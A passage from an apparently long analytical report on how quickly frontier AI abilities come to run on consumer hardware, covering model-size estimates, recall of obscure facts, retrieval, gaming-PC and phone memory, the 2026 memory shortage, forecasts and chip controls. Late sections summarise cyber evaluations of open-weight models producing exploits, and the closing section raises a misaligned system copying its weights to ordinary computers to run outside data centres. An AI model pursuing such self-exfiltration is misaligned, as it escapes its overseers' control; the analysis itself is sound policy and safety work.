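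The second problem was that 131 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Some were about researchers who shared a name with others in the field, and one asked which country Cape Simpson is in, though there are capes of that name in Greenland, Alaska and Antarctica.

| Analysis | Estimate for GPT-5.5 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Li's first version | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29 trillion |
| Benjamin and Lawrence | 1.5 trillion | 0.26 to 8.3 trillion |
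| Li's revised version | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

Benjamin and Lawrence don't consider their own figure reliable either. The revised method also scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so it counts caution as ignorance. Its estimates would mean that Anthropic's Claude Opus shrank from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals. The sizes of closed models therefore remain uncertain by about a factor of ten, and these estimates are too unreliable for working out what hardware such a model would need.

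The finding about time is much more robust. Benjamin and Lawrence tested it on the 96 dated models in the first version. They allowed for differences between companies and model families, left out the reasoning versions, removed the open models used to sort the questions, and scored with and without the floor. In every test, the change stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero.

They do object to Li's claim that this "falsifies" the densing law, which was never meant to cover obscure facts. The evidence better fits their narrower reading, that models of a given size have not become better at recalling facts about rare subjects, while many have improved dramatically at other tasks. The result also describes what developers have done so far. Developers could still raise a small model's score on chosen subjects by repeating facts about them more often in training.

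### Which facts a small model keeps

How often a fact appears in the training text matters as well as the size of the model. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly works on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the works existed and were relevant. For the 16 dense models, they fitted the formula

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z = 1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19

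P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, used as a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training text. The formula explains 60% of the variation in scores. For a 35-billion-parameter model, it predicts a score of 0.47 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.10 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

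DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 and 0.43 on these topics. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their published constants give about 33 trillion, which is still about 20 times the size of DeepSeek's model. The scores of models of the same size differed by up to 0.23, so the choice of training text matters too.

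Models don't necessarily store every fact about a famous subject. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, models correctly named prominent places and institutions 73% of the time, but gave the right founding year only 47% of the time. Many texts mention a famous bridge, but few include the year it opened.

### Can a small model look facts up instead?

Storing reference works on a computer costs far less than having a model memorise them. English Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words in early 2024. At six bytes per word, that is about 27 GB of plain text, which fits on an ordinary laptop's drive. The model still needs memory to read the text it retrieves. In Qwen3-32B, 10,000 tokens add 2.6 GB to the key-value cache.

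A small model can recover much of its missing knowledge by looking things up. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested models on 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, which produces energy by compressing small fuel capsules. Google's Gemma 4 scored 34.7 from memory, 48.5 with one literature-search tool and 49.4 with another. It improved mainly by making fewer serious errors, but still scored below the four best models. GPT-5.4 gained much less from searching, probably because it had already learned more of the material. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) likewise found that small models with good retrieval came close to larger systems when the answer was in the retrieved papers, but that size still mattered for complex reasoning.

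Retrieval can also make a weak model worse. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested four older models with 0.36 to 7 billion parameters on 200 questions, and all four did better without the retrieved text. The 3-billion-parameter model answered 19.5% of the questions correctly from memory and at most 12% with retrieval. The test accepted only exact answers, which lowered all the scores, but more lenient marking did not change the conclusion.

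A model also has to search when it lacks the facts it needs. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) found that small models searched less often than models with 8 billion parameters or more, even though they had less knowledge. They often invented an answer or failed to call the search tool correctly. After training on a larger model's successful searches, a 1.7-billion-parameter model made 1.9 searches per question and got 47.9% right, while the larger model made 3.0 and got 60.3%. Most of the remaining failures came from searching too little or inventing facts.

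*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) describes small models that don't have to decide whether to search. They keep common knowledge and reasoning in parameters that are always in use, and rarer knowledge in a large bank of additional parameters. The program automatically fetches a small block from the bank to suit the text. Models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters became better at giving the atomic numbers of elements when about a tenth of their parameters were used for these blocks. The bank can be kept in cheaper storage, but the facts still take up space there.

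Both approaches depend on the text containing a clue to the missing fact. A question about when a university opened includes the name to search for, but a patient's list of symptoms doesn't include the name of the rare disease causing them, and a mathematical problem doesn't include the name of the obscure theorem that would solve it. A larger model may make the connection from memory, while a small one may search only for the explanations it has already learned. None of these experiments tests this directly, but the small models tended to guess instead of searching, which suggests that they would often stop too early.

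## How much capable hardware do people already own?

Tens of millions of home computers can run a model with 10 to 20 billion parameters. Only a few million have a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, the amount the best small models of late 2026 need at 4 bits per parameter. Many more computers can run some of those models from ordinary memory, but more slowly. A worldwide memory shortage is making new computers and phones more expensive, and the amount of memory in people's computers has barely grown since late 2025.

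### Graphics memory in gaming computers

The best regular count comes from Steam, Valve's online store for computer games, which collects hardware details each month from users who agree to share them. Its figures for graphics memory can mislead, though. The share of computers with 16 GB rose from 8.1% in November 2025 (Steam, 2025) to 27.2% in September 2026 (Steam, 2026). Valve had changed how Steam records graphics memory, as TweakTown's *Valve updates Steam to fix incorrect GPU data* describes, and the rise is too large to come from gamers buying new cards in those ten months. According to TweakTown (2026), the results include graphics built into the main processor, which use the computer's ordinary memory. HotHardware suspects that many of the 16 GB entries are computers with such graphics. The September results also list 1% of computers with 22 GB, a size that no common gaming card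 has.

Adding up the individual card models on Steam's list gives a more believable count than the memory figures, which put 24 GB cards in 5.5% of computers. The three main 24 GB cards (Nvidia's RTX 4090 and RTX 3090 and AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX) are in 1.4% of computers.

| Graphics memory | Steam's memory figures, November 2025 | Steam's memory figures, September 2026 | Sum of listed cards, September 2026 | Computers, if Steam has 100 million |
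|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 33.4% | 26.7% | 30–37% | 30–37 million |
| 12 GB | 19.2% | 13.1% | 16% | 16 million |
| 16 GB | 8.1% | 27.2% | 8–15% | 8–15 million |
| 24 GB | 2.2% | 5.5% | 1.4% | 1.4 million |
| 32 GB | 0.6% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0.4 million |

The ranges are wide because three popular cards, including the RTX 5060 Ti, come with either 8 or 16 GB and Steam doesn't separate the versions. The list also leaves out rare cards, so the true numbers are somewhat higher. Valve doesn't say how many computers use Steam, but it reported 132 million monthly users for 2021, so 100 million computers is a cautious round figure.

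Small monthly changes in the survey mean little. In September, the share of users with Steam set to Simplified Chinese jumped from 24% to 31%, and the RTX 5070's share rose from 3.6% to 5.9%. A month later the card was back at 3.8% (Schroth, 2026, *November Steam Survey*). September's 16% share for 12 GB cards is therefore probably too high. The same calculation for August gives 13.5%.

### Which models fit on which device

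A typical 4-bit file takes up about 0.6 GB per billion parameters. If a graphics card keeps 2 GB free for the text and working memory, the largest model it can hold is

parameters in billions = (memory in GB − 2) ÷ 0.6

In computers and phones with shared memory, that memory also has to hold the operating system and other programs, so the table reserves 4 GB on these devices instead of 2 GB. Most bandwidth figures come from the manufacturers. Prices are approximate US launch prices, except for the ordinary laptop, and many devices cost more now.

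| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | Price | Largest model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 5060 | 8 GB | 448 GB/s | $299 | 10 billion |
| GeForce RTX 3060 | 12 GB | 360 GB/s | $329 | 17 billion |
| GeForce RTX 5070 | 12 GB | 672 GB/s | $549 | 17 billion |
| GeForce RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | 896 GB/s | $749 | 23 billion |
| GeForce RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | $1,599 | 37 billion |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,790 GB/s | $1,999 | 50 billion |
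| Ordinary Windows laptop | 16 GB, shared | About 50 GB/s | Under $500 on offer | 20 billion |
| MacBook Air, M4 | 16 GB, shared | 120 GB/s | $999 | 20 billion |
| Nvidia DGX Spark (small desktop) | 128 GB, shared | 273 GB/s | $3,999 | 207 billion |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 512 GB, shared | 819 GB/s | $9,499 | 847 billion |
| Flagship phone | 12 GB, shared | 77 GB/s | About $1,000 | 13 billion |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super (board for robots and cameras) | 8 GB, shared | 102 GB/s | $249 | 7 billion |

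Graphics cards come in fixed memory sizes, so compressing a model a little more can let it fit on many more computers. At 4 bits, Qwen3.8-27B takes up about 16 GB, which is slightly too much for a 16 GB card, and only about 2% of Steam users' computers have a card that can hold it. The 3-bit NariQ version, which only one study has tested, takes up 10.1 GB. It fits on a 12 GB card with room for about 16,000 tokens of text, which raises the share to between 26% and 33%.

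Tens of millions of gaming computers have enough ordinary memory to run a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, far more than the few million that have a large graphics card. In August 2026, 44% of Steam's computers had at least 32 GB of memory, enough for a 4-bit version of Qwen4-35B-A3B. Generating each token requires reading only about 1.5 GB, so a processor with a memory bandwidth of 50 GB a second could generate up to 33 tokens a second. With a dense 27-billion-parameter model, the same processor could generate at most three a second.

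### Computers and phones outside Steam

Most computers are not on Steam. The market research company IDC expects makers to ship 255 million PCs in 2026, 13.9% fewer than in 2025 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). That implies about 296 million in 2025. If a PC lasts five years and makers shipped around 270 million in a typical year, people and companies own about 1.3 billion. Most of the PCs not on Steam are probably office and family machines without a separate graphics card, so which AI models they can run depends on their ordinary memory.

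Apple no longer publishes how many Macs it sells. If it has sold about 25 million a year since it began switching to its own chips in late 2020, there are around 150 million Macs with fast shared memory, though relatively few have 32 GB or more. Small desktops such as the DGX Spark, similar machines with AMD's Ryzen AI Max chips, and Jetson boards with enough memory for a large model are newer and far more specialised, so there are probably far fewer of them.

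Phones are by far the most numerous devices. Makers shipped 1.27 billion in 2025, so if a phone lasts four years, nearly 5 billion are in use. But 533 million of the phones shipped in 2025 cost less than $200, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). Phones at that price seldom have much spare memory, and many could run only a model with a few billion parameters, if any.

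### Why "trillions of operations per second" says little

Makers often advertise AI hardware by its peak trillions of operations per second (TOPS), but memory bandwidth also limits how fast it can generate text. Nvidia gives about 1,000 TOPS for both the RTX 5070 and the DGX Spark. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 4 GB. At that size, the RTX 5070's bandwidth allows up to 168 tokens a second, while the DGX Spark's allows up to 68.

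Even at 168 tokens a second, the RTX 5070 would use only about 0.3% of the advertised figure, which also assumes a 4-bit model with half its weights pruned.

Laptop and phone makers advertise similar numbers for their neural processors, which are circuits designed for AI. These circuits save power and can process a long prompt faster. But they usually load the model's weights from the same memory as the rest of the chip, so they do little to increase how fast the model generates text.

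### Home computers and data centres

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, has about 9 times the memory bandwidth of an RTX 3060 graphics card and performs about 19 times as many 16-bit operations per second. If there are 100 million gaming computers and the average one is as fast as an RTX 3060, together they match about 11 million H100s in memory bandwidth and 5 million in processing power. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold worldwide had the processing power of over 15 million H100s, about three times as much as the gaming computers, and data centres have added many more chips since.

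The comparison is very different for memory. Fifteen million H100s with 80 GB each have 1.2 billion GB in total. The world's PCs and phones have about 30 billion GB, even if the average is only 8 GB per PC and 4 GB per phone. But nearly all of that memory is slow, each device has only a small amount, and owners need much of it for other programs.

These totals also can't just be added up, because the connections between homes are too slow. Amazon's model Ergo, for example, needs 550 GB at 4 bits. Its layers could be spread over 55 homes, each with an RTX 3060 holding 10 GB of weights, but each token would have to pass through all 55 in turn. The amount of data is small, but if each step between homes takes 30 milliseconds, one token takes at least 1.65 seconds. A task of 100,000 tokens would take 46 hours, even if the cards calculated instantly. The homes could process many texts at once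 to raise their total output, but each text would still take just as long.

Training across home computers is harder still. In the simplest method, every machine has to share its proposed changes to all the weights after each step. For a 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, those changes take up 64 GB. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take about seven hours to send them, while the links between H100s in a server take a fraction of a second. Some training methods exchange changes less often or compress them, which reduces this gap but doesn't close it. Home computers can therefore be combined effectively only for work that divides into separate tasks, each small enough for one machine.

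### The memory shortage of 2026

AI data centres now compete with home devices for the same chips. IDC (2025) explained early in the shortage that memory makers had moved production from ordinary memory to the more profitable kinds used in AI servers. By December 2026, long-term supply agreements and fixed AI orders took up about half the available capacity for both working memory (DRAM) and storage chips (NAND), according to IDC figures that Gangwar reports. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, the average price of DRAM rose 47% and that of NAND 63% (Faisal, 2026, *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*).

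| IDC's forecast, December 2026 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average phone price | About $455 | $586 | $682 |
| Phones under $200 shipped | 533 million | – | 180 million |
| PCs shipped | About 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

IDC expects the average PC to cost 34.8% more in the last quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and prices to rise by another 15.7% in 2027.

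The rise in the average phone price overstates how much more a given phone costs. As GeekRadar points out, the average rises when cheap models disappear, even if no price changes. Phones under $200 were 42% of the market in 2025 and are forecast to be 19% in 2027. If they cost $130 on average and prices within each group stayed the same, this shift alone would account for more than half of the forecast increase, raising the average from $455 to about $585. The estimate is rough, since some phones leave the under-$200 group only because their prices rise.

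Most of the lost sales are of phones that could run very little. IDC's figures imply that shipments of phones costing $200 or more will rise slightly, from 734 million in 2025 to 773 million in 2027. Popal and Jeronimo (2026), writing for IDC in February, expected phones under $100 to become permanently unprofitable to make, so the drop in sales of the cheapest phones may last.

In February, IDC (2026) expected phone shipments to grow by 1.9% in 2027, but it now expects them to fall by 12.6%. Because the forecast changed so much, IDC's figures for 2027 are best taken as showing the direction of change rather than the exact amount.

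### Has memory per device stopped growing?

The share of gaming computers with capable hardware has roughly stalled. The share with at least 32 GB of ordinary memory was 44.1% in November 2025 and 44.2% in August 2026. Over the same period, the share with one of the four main cards that have 24 or 32 GB of graphics memory fell from 2.1% to 1.9%. We compare with August rather than September because its mix of languages was closer to the previous November's.

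A change in who answered the Steam survey explains October's reported drop in computer memory much better than rising prices do. The share of computers with 32 GB of RAM fell by more than five points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Steam Survey shockwaves felt as proportion of 32GB RAM systems drops*. Giannotti (2026), in *Steam revela novo perfil do PC gamer com placas usadas*, reported that the most common amounts of both ordinary and graphics memory had halved. HardverFokusz.hu's *Visszatért a 16 GB RAM és az RTX 3060 a Steamre* (2026) attributed the drop to rising prices, but high prices can't remove memory from millions of existing computers within a month. The drop also roughly cancelled September's unusual rise of 4.8 points.

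IDC expected some makers to cut memory in new devices instead of raising prices, according to iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026*. A phone that came with 12 GB a year earlier might now have 8 GB at the same price, and basic PCs would also come with less. By the table's method, the largest 4-bit model that phone could run would shrink from 13 billion parameters to 7 billion. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Microsoft is adapting Windows 11 to run better on computers with 8 GB, and that graphics card makers are returning to the RTX 3060 because newer cards are scarce and expensive.

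The shortage slows the replacement of hardware people already own. IDC doesn't expect supply to improve until the second half of 2028, and much of the new capacity will go to AI and other servers first.

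## When could a model like today's strongest fit on an ordinary computer?

A model that matches OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on benchmarks will probably fit on a good gaming card sometime in 2027. Matching it on unfamiliar work could take until 2028 or later, and a model that small will probably never match its recall of obscure facts. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is no longer the strongest model, but outsiders have at least estimated its size.

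### A projection from GPT-5.5's size

Benjamin and Lawrence estimate that GPT-5.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, though they don't consider the figure reliable. At 4 bits per weight, a model of that size needs 750 GB of memory. A good consumer GPU has 24 GB, so a model with GPT-5.5's ability would have to be about 31 times smaller (750 ÷ 24) to fit on one.

If that size halves every 3.5 months, as in the densing law, then

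months needed = 3.5 × log₂ 31 ≈ 17

which means around September 2027. If it falls only 3-fold a year, then

years needed = ln 31 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 3.1

which means mid-2029. The 3-fold rate describes the price of running open-weight models. Nobody has measured it for model size, so here it only stands in for a slower decline.

The next table repeats the calculation for both ends of Benjamin and Lawrence's estimate and for the 4.7 trillion parameters in Li's revised analysis.

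| Assumed size of GPT-5.5 | Weights at 4 bits | Reduction needed | Size halves every 3.5 months | Size falls 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 trillion | 130 GB | 5.4× | 8.5 months | 1.5 years |
| 1.5 trillion | 750 GB | 31× | 17 months | 3.1 years |
| 4.7 trillion | 2,350 GB | 98× | 23 months | 4.2 years |
| 8.3 trillion | 4,150 GB | 173× | 26 months | 4.7 years |

The full range runs from January 2027 to the end of 2030. Each doubling of the large model's size adds 3.5 months to the wait at the fast rate and 7.6 months at the slow one. Fitting the model on a 12 GB card, which is far more common than a 24 GB one, adds the same amount. Leaving room for text and using realistic file sizes adds another one to three months.

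### Would the method have worked in the past?

Epoch AI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) let us test the method on older models. The table below pairs each large model with a later one that scored at least as high and fits in 24 GB at 4 bits.

| Large model (ECI score) | Parameters | Small model that matched it | Fast rate | Slow rate | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (126.0) | 1.8 trillion (estimate) | Gemma 3 27B, March 2025 (131.1) | 18 months | 40 months | 24 months |
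| GPT-4, June 2023 (121.8) | 1.8 trillion (estimate) | Gemma 2 27B, June 2024 (122.5) | 18 months | 40 months | 12 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 (129.1) | 405 billion | Gemma 3 27B, March 2025 (131.1) | 11 months | 23 months | 8 months |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 (133.1) | 671 billion | Magistral Small, June 2025 (133.2) | 13 months | 29 months | 5 months |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (139.9) | 671 billion | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, February 2026 (144.9) | 13 months | 29 months | 13 months |

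The slow rate was too pessimistic in all five cases. The fast rate was too pessimistic in three, about right in one and too optimistic in one. Some of the actual times may be overstated, because Epoch AI hasn't scored every small model and an unscored one may have reached the same level earlier.

The method assumes that a large model is as efficient for its size as the best small models of its day. Many large models aren't, which would explain why small models matched them earlier than predicted. DeepSeek-V3 is a special case because its match, Magistral Small, reasons in writing before it answers, and V3 doesn't. R1 also reasons, so its comparison is fairer, and the fast rate was almost exactly right for it.

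### A projection from the lag

A second method, based on ECI scores, can be used without knowing the large model's size. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Small models have improved almost as fast, from 122.5 for Gemma 2 27B in June 2024 to 144.9 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in February 2026, or about 13 points a year. GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, another 13 points higher, so at that rate a small model should match it around February 2027. That is ten months after GPT-5.5's release, the same lag as the first method gave, though both estimates rely on the same Qwen model.

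With a ten-month lag, a match for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, would arrive around September 2027. It could take longer if that model is unusually large. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size of any Fable model, but Willison suspects, based on Claude Fable 5's speed, price and knowledge, that it may be the largest model yet from any company.

Models that run on home computers may lag the strongest models by 11 to 22 months on private tests. A match for GPT-5.5 would then arrive between March 2027 and February 2028, and one for Claude Fable 5.2 between October 2027 and September 2028.

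### What others have forecast

Pateder predicts in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* that a model at the level of Claude Fable 5 will run in 16 GB of memory by early 2029, on the kind of MacBook Air that people already own. Pateder assumes that open-weight models of any size trail the frontier by about four months, which is close to the 3.4 months that yaroslavvb (2026) measured for GLM-5.2 in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. The forecast is for equal benchmark scores, and Pateder expects equal performance in real work to take another 6 to 12 months.

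Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so Pateder allows a little over two and a half years. By the method above, that is between the times predicted by the fast and slow rates if the model has about half a trillion to 15 trillion parameters. Because that range is so wide, the forecast is reasonable but hard to test against the size trend.

In the talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects a model as capable as GLM-5.2 to run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, about 18 months after the talk. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, so its 4-bit weights take up about 12 times the card's 32 GB of memory. Closing that gap would take 12 months at the fast rate and 27 months at the slow rate. Osman called the forecast conservative, and by one measure it was, because Qwen3.8-27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index in August 2026. But Osman didn't name a test for comparing the models'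 capabilities, so that score doesn't settle whether the forecast has come true.

Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolated the shrinking gap between open-weight and closed models and predicted that it would close on that date. When the date came, the best open-weight model was still 93 days behind on the Progress Index. Small models could likewise keep improving quickly without ever catching up with the frontier.

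Lambert expects a more uneven spread in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). He suggests that closed companies could pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback, which developers of downloaded models don't receive. Open models would do best in repetitive, automated tasks. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Lambert also finds closed models more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, but is surprised that the closed models' lead hasn't grown, given how much more computation their developers have.

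### Can the decline continue?

Xiao and colleagues believe the densing law will hold "for a considerable period", but they base this only on the general potential of language models. Matching GPT-5.5 within 17 months requires five more halvings in a row.

Recent progress shows no sign of slowing. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best model for a 128 GB MacBook Pro went from 10 to 47 points on the Intelligence Index between May 2024 and May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. The index has no natural unit, so it can't show that intelligence doubled, but the improvement is large.

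The amount of training text per active parameter is one source of the improvement, and it can't keep growing at this pace for long. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Three more years at that rate would multiply it by 30, so a model like Qwen3-8B would be trained on over 1,000 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion. Developers would have to generate most of that text or find other ways to improve small models.

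Better quantization could help a little. If 2.5 bits per weight became as dependable as 4 bits, a model matching today's strongest would fit on an ordinary computer two months earlier at the fast rate and five months earlier at the slow one.

### Would a model with the same score be as capable?

A small model can match a large one on a particular task long before it does so in general. After researchers reported that GPT-6 Astra could interpret the raw weights of another model, Willison got Qwen3.8-27B to do the same on a laptop, but only on one of their examples. *How far behind are open models?* made a wider comparison and found that open-weight models trailed further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones, so dates based on public scores are probably too early for most real work.

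The projection doesn't apply to recalling obscure facts, because models of a given size have hardly improved at it. A 24 GB card holds at most 48 billion parameters at 4 bits each. On the trend fitted in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a model of that size answers about 51% of the paper's questions, while one with 1.5 trillion parameters answers about 75%. Even at the top of the uncertainty range for progress over time, 17 months of better training would close only about 6 points of that 24-point gap.

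### Who releases it, and how fast does it have to run?

The projection also assumes that someone trains a suitable small model and publishes its weights. If Alibaba, Google and the other main developers sold access to their best small models instead, people at home would have only the last versions whose weights were published. Lambert thinks the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. This assumption is the hardest to put a date on because it depends on what a few companies decide.

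People who can tolerate very slow output can already run GLM-5.2 from disk on a laptop with 25 GB of memory, at up to 0.1 tokens a second. That is too slow for an agent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allows each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its simulated network attacks. If a model used all of them but wrote only 1% and read the rest, the laptop would need almost four months for the writing alone.

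### Dangerous abilities: skill or rare knowledge?

Most of the evidence is about hacking, which seems to depend more on skill than on rare facts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

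In October, Epoch AI reported a similar lag of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3. If hacking relied heavily on obscure facts, open-weight models would probably trail further behind, since the largest closed models likely store more of them. An attacker can also give the model much of the information it needs. In another test, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

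These models are far too large for a home computer, and none of the tests included one that would fit. At the start of 2026, general ability reached gaming cards about four months later than it reached server-sized open models. If the same is true of hacking, the lag at home would be 8 to 11 months. It could be longer for attacks with many steps, where GLM-5.2 was further behind. AISI couldn't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't follow a long plan through.

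A steady lag may also fail to predict how quickly open-weight models catch up after a sudden jump. AISI measured some of its largest ever gains in April 2026, from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and warns that its results don't show whether open-weight models will repeat them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

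AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so the hacking results don't show how soon a model on a home computer could help someone make a biological weapon. That work may depend more on specialist knowledge, which small models lack. But in the fusion research test, Gemma 4 found much of the knowledge it lacked by searching the literature. Poor recall would therefore offer little protection where the necessary facts are published and the model can work out what to search for.

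## What does the shrinking footprint mean for limiting AI through control of chips?

Chip controls delay someone who wants to run a model of a fixed ability by perhaps one or two years, but they delay someone who wants to train a frontier model, or run thousands of copies, for much longer. Laws that define risky models by the computation used in training face a separate problem, because training a model of a given ability takes less computation each year.

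### Wider access and a higher frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why efficiency helps small and large developers at the same time. They write a model's performance as

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

where f_h turns dollars into operations and f_a turns operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. As both improve, a given performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. In one of their examples, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

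If algorithms improve 6-fold a year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, and chips deliver twice as many operations per dollar every two years, a dollar goes about 8.5 times as far each year. The table applies this rate to an ability that costs $100 million to train at the start. The last two columns give the value of each budget in starting-year dollars.

| Year | Cost of the original ability | What $1 million buys | What $100 million buys |
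|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $1 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $12 million | $8.5 million | $850 million |
| 2 | $1.4 million | $72 million | $7.2 billion |
| 3 | $160,000 | $610 million | $61 billion |

The developer with $1 million reaches the original ability after 26 months, but the larger developer has also advanced and is still 26 months ahead. If the larger developer also doubles its spending every two years, its lead grows to 30 months after two years. It may also gain more from new algorithms, since many of them help large training runs more than small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*).

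The lags observed since 2023 roughly fit this account. Models that fit on a gaming card gained about 13 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index while the frontier gained 14, so access spread and the leaders stayed ahead. But followers have caught up sooner than the calculation implies. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. At 8.5-fold a year, a tenfold gap means a lag of 13 months, yet in 2026 open-weight models trailed closed ones by about 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. The comparison is rough, since companies don't use all their computation for training. Followers can also learn from published methods and from the leaders' outputs, which the simple version of the model leaves out.

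Leaders lose their advantage on a task when there is little left to gain, a point Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further efficiency gains mainly helped everyone else. Contest mathematics may be close to this point. Muse Glimmer, which fits on a gaming card, scored 94.7% on AIME 2026, so a larger model can beat it by only about five points. The gap is still wide on the newest version of the Intelligence Index, where Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 25 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

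### Does control of chips expire?

On 5 December 2026, backslashN (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that cheaper training is "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring computation. The post gives the example of Plan A, a proposal under which developers could safely publish their algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster of chips large enough to use them. If smaller clusters are enough, publication also helps anyone with an unmonitored cluster. Another user replied that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

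The best reply in the thread comes from Vladimir Nesov, who says that whether chip controls can work depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. Suppose Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and newer methods have cut the requirement to a third. A secret project would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it, which would take 10,000 H100s about four months at full speed. Both of Nesov's numbers are guesses. Even if they are right, another year of 6-fold progress would reduce the requirement to under 2 × 10²⁵, so the need for computation would only delay the problem.

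Once a model's weights are public, nobody has to repeat the training, and only the hardware to run it matters. Chip controls could then contain a particular model for longer than they contain an ability, because the large yearly reductions in hardware come from new models, while compressing an existing one brings mostly a one-time saving. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it will still need about 1,400 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter in 2030. Scarce chips could still limit who runs it at a useful speed long after a different model with the same scores fits on a gaming card. This does little to stop someone who wants the ability, since they can download the newer model, but it matters more if the danger lies in one particular set of weights.

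Pilz and colleagues accept that dangerous abilities will spread, but see value in the delay before they do. Large developers usually discover such abilities first, so they can warn others and use their stronger models to find and fix weaknesses. For hacking, AISI and Epoch AI found that large open-weight models lag roughly four to seven months behind the leading models. Models that can run on home computers probably lag a few months more.

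The strongest objection to relying on this delay, also from Pilz and colleagues, is that some fields favour the attacker. Even a very good protein-prediction model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Software is easier to defend, but the fix has to reach users in time. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, because the fixes revealed where the flaws were. Publishing a model's weights ends the delay for that model at once and can't be reversed.

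Chips also limit how many copies someone can run. Pilz and colleagues argue that large developers could still defend effectively near a performance ceiling by running more copies, or faster ones. A comparison with home computers supports this. Suppose 10,000 gaming computers each generate 120 tokens a second with Qwen4-35B-A3B, or 1.2 million in total. The model needs about 6 billion operations per token and an H100 performs about 1,000 trillion a second, so about seven H100s could in theory match all 10,000 computers. If the H100s reached only a tenth of their peak, about 70 would be enough. A data centre has this advantage because it generates many texts at once, while each home computer in the example generates only one.

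But one copy of a model is enough to cause some kinds of harm, since an attacker who gets a working method from it can use that method repeatedly without running the model again. The number of copies matters more for work that can be split among them, such as searching millions of lines of code for flaws or running experiments to improve AI.

### A misaligned system without a data centre

A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Pilz and colleagues warn that even if the leading developers recognise such a system and don't deploy it, efficiency gains will eventually let less careful developers build one. The footprint evidence also helps answer the narrower question of what a misaligned system could still run if it copied its weights to ordinary computers and then lost all access to data centres.

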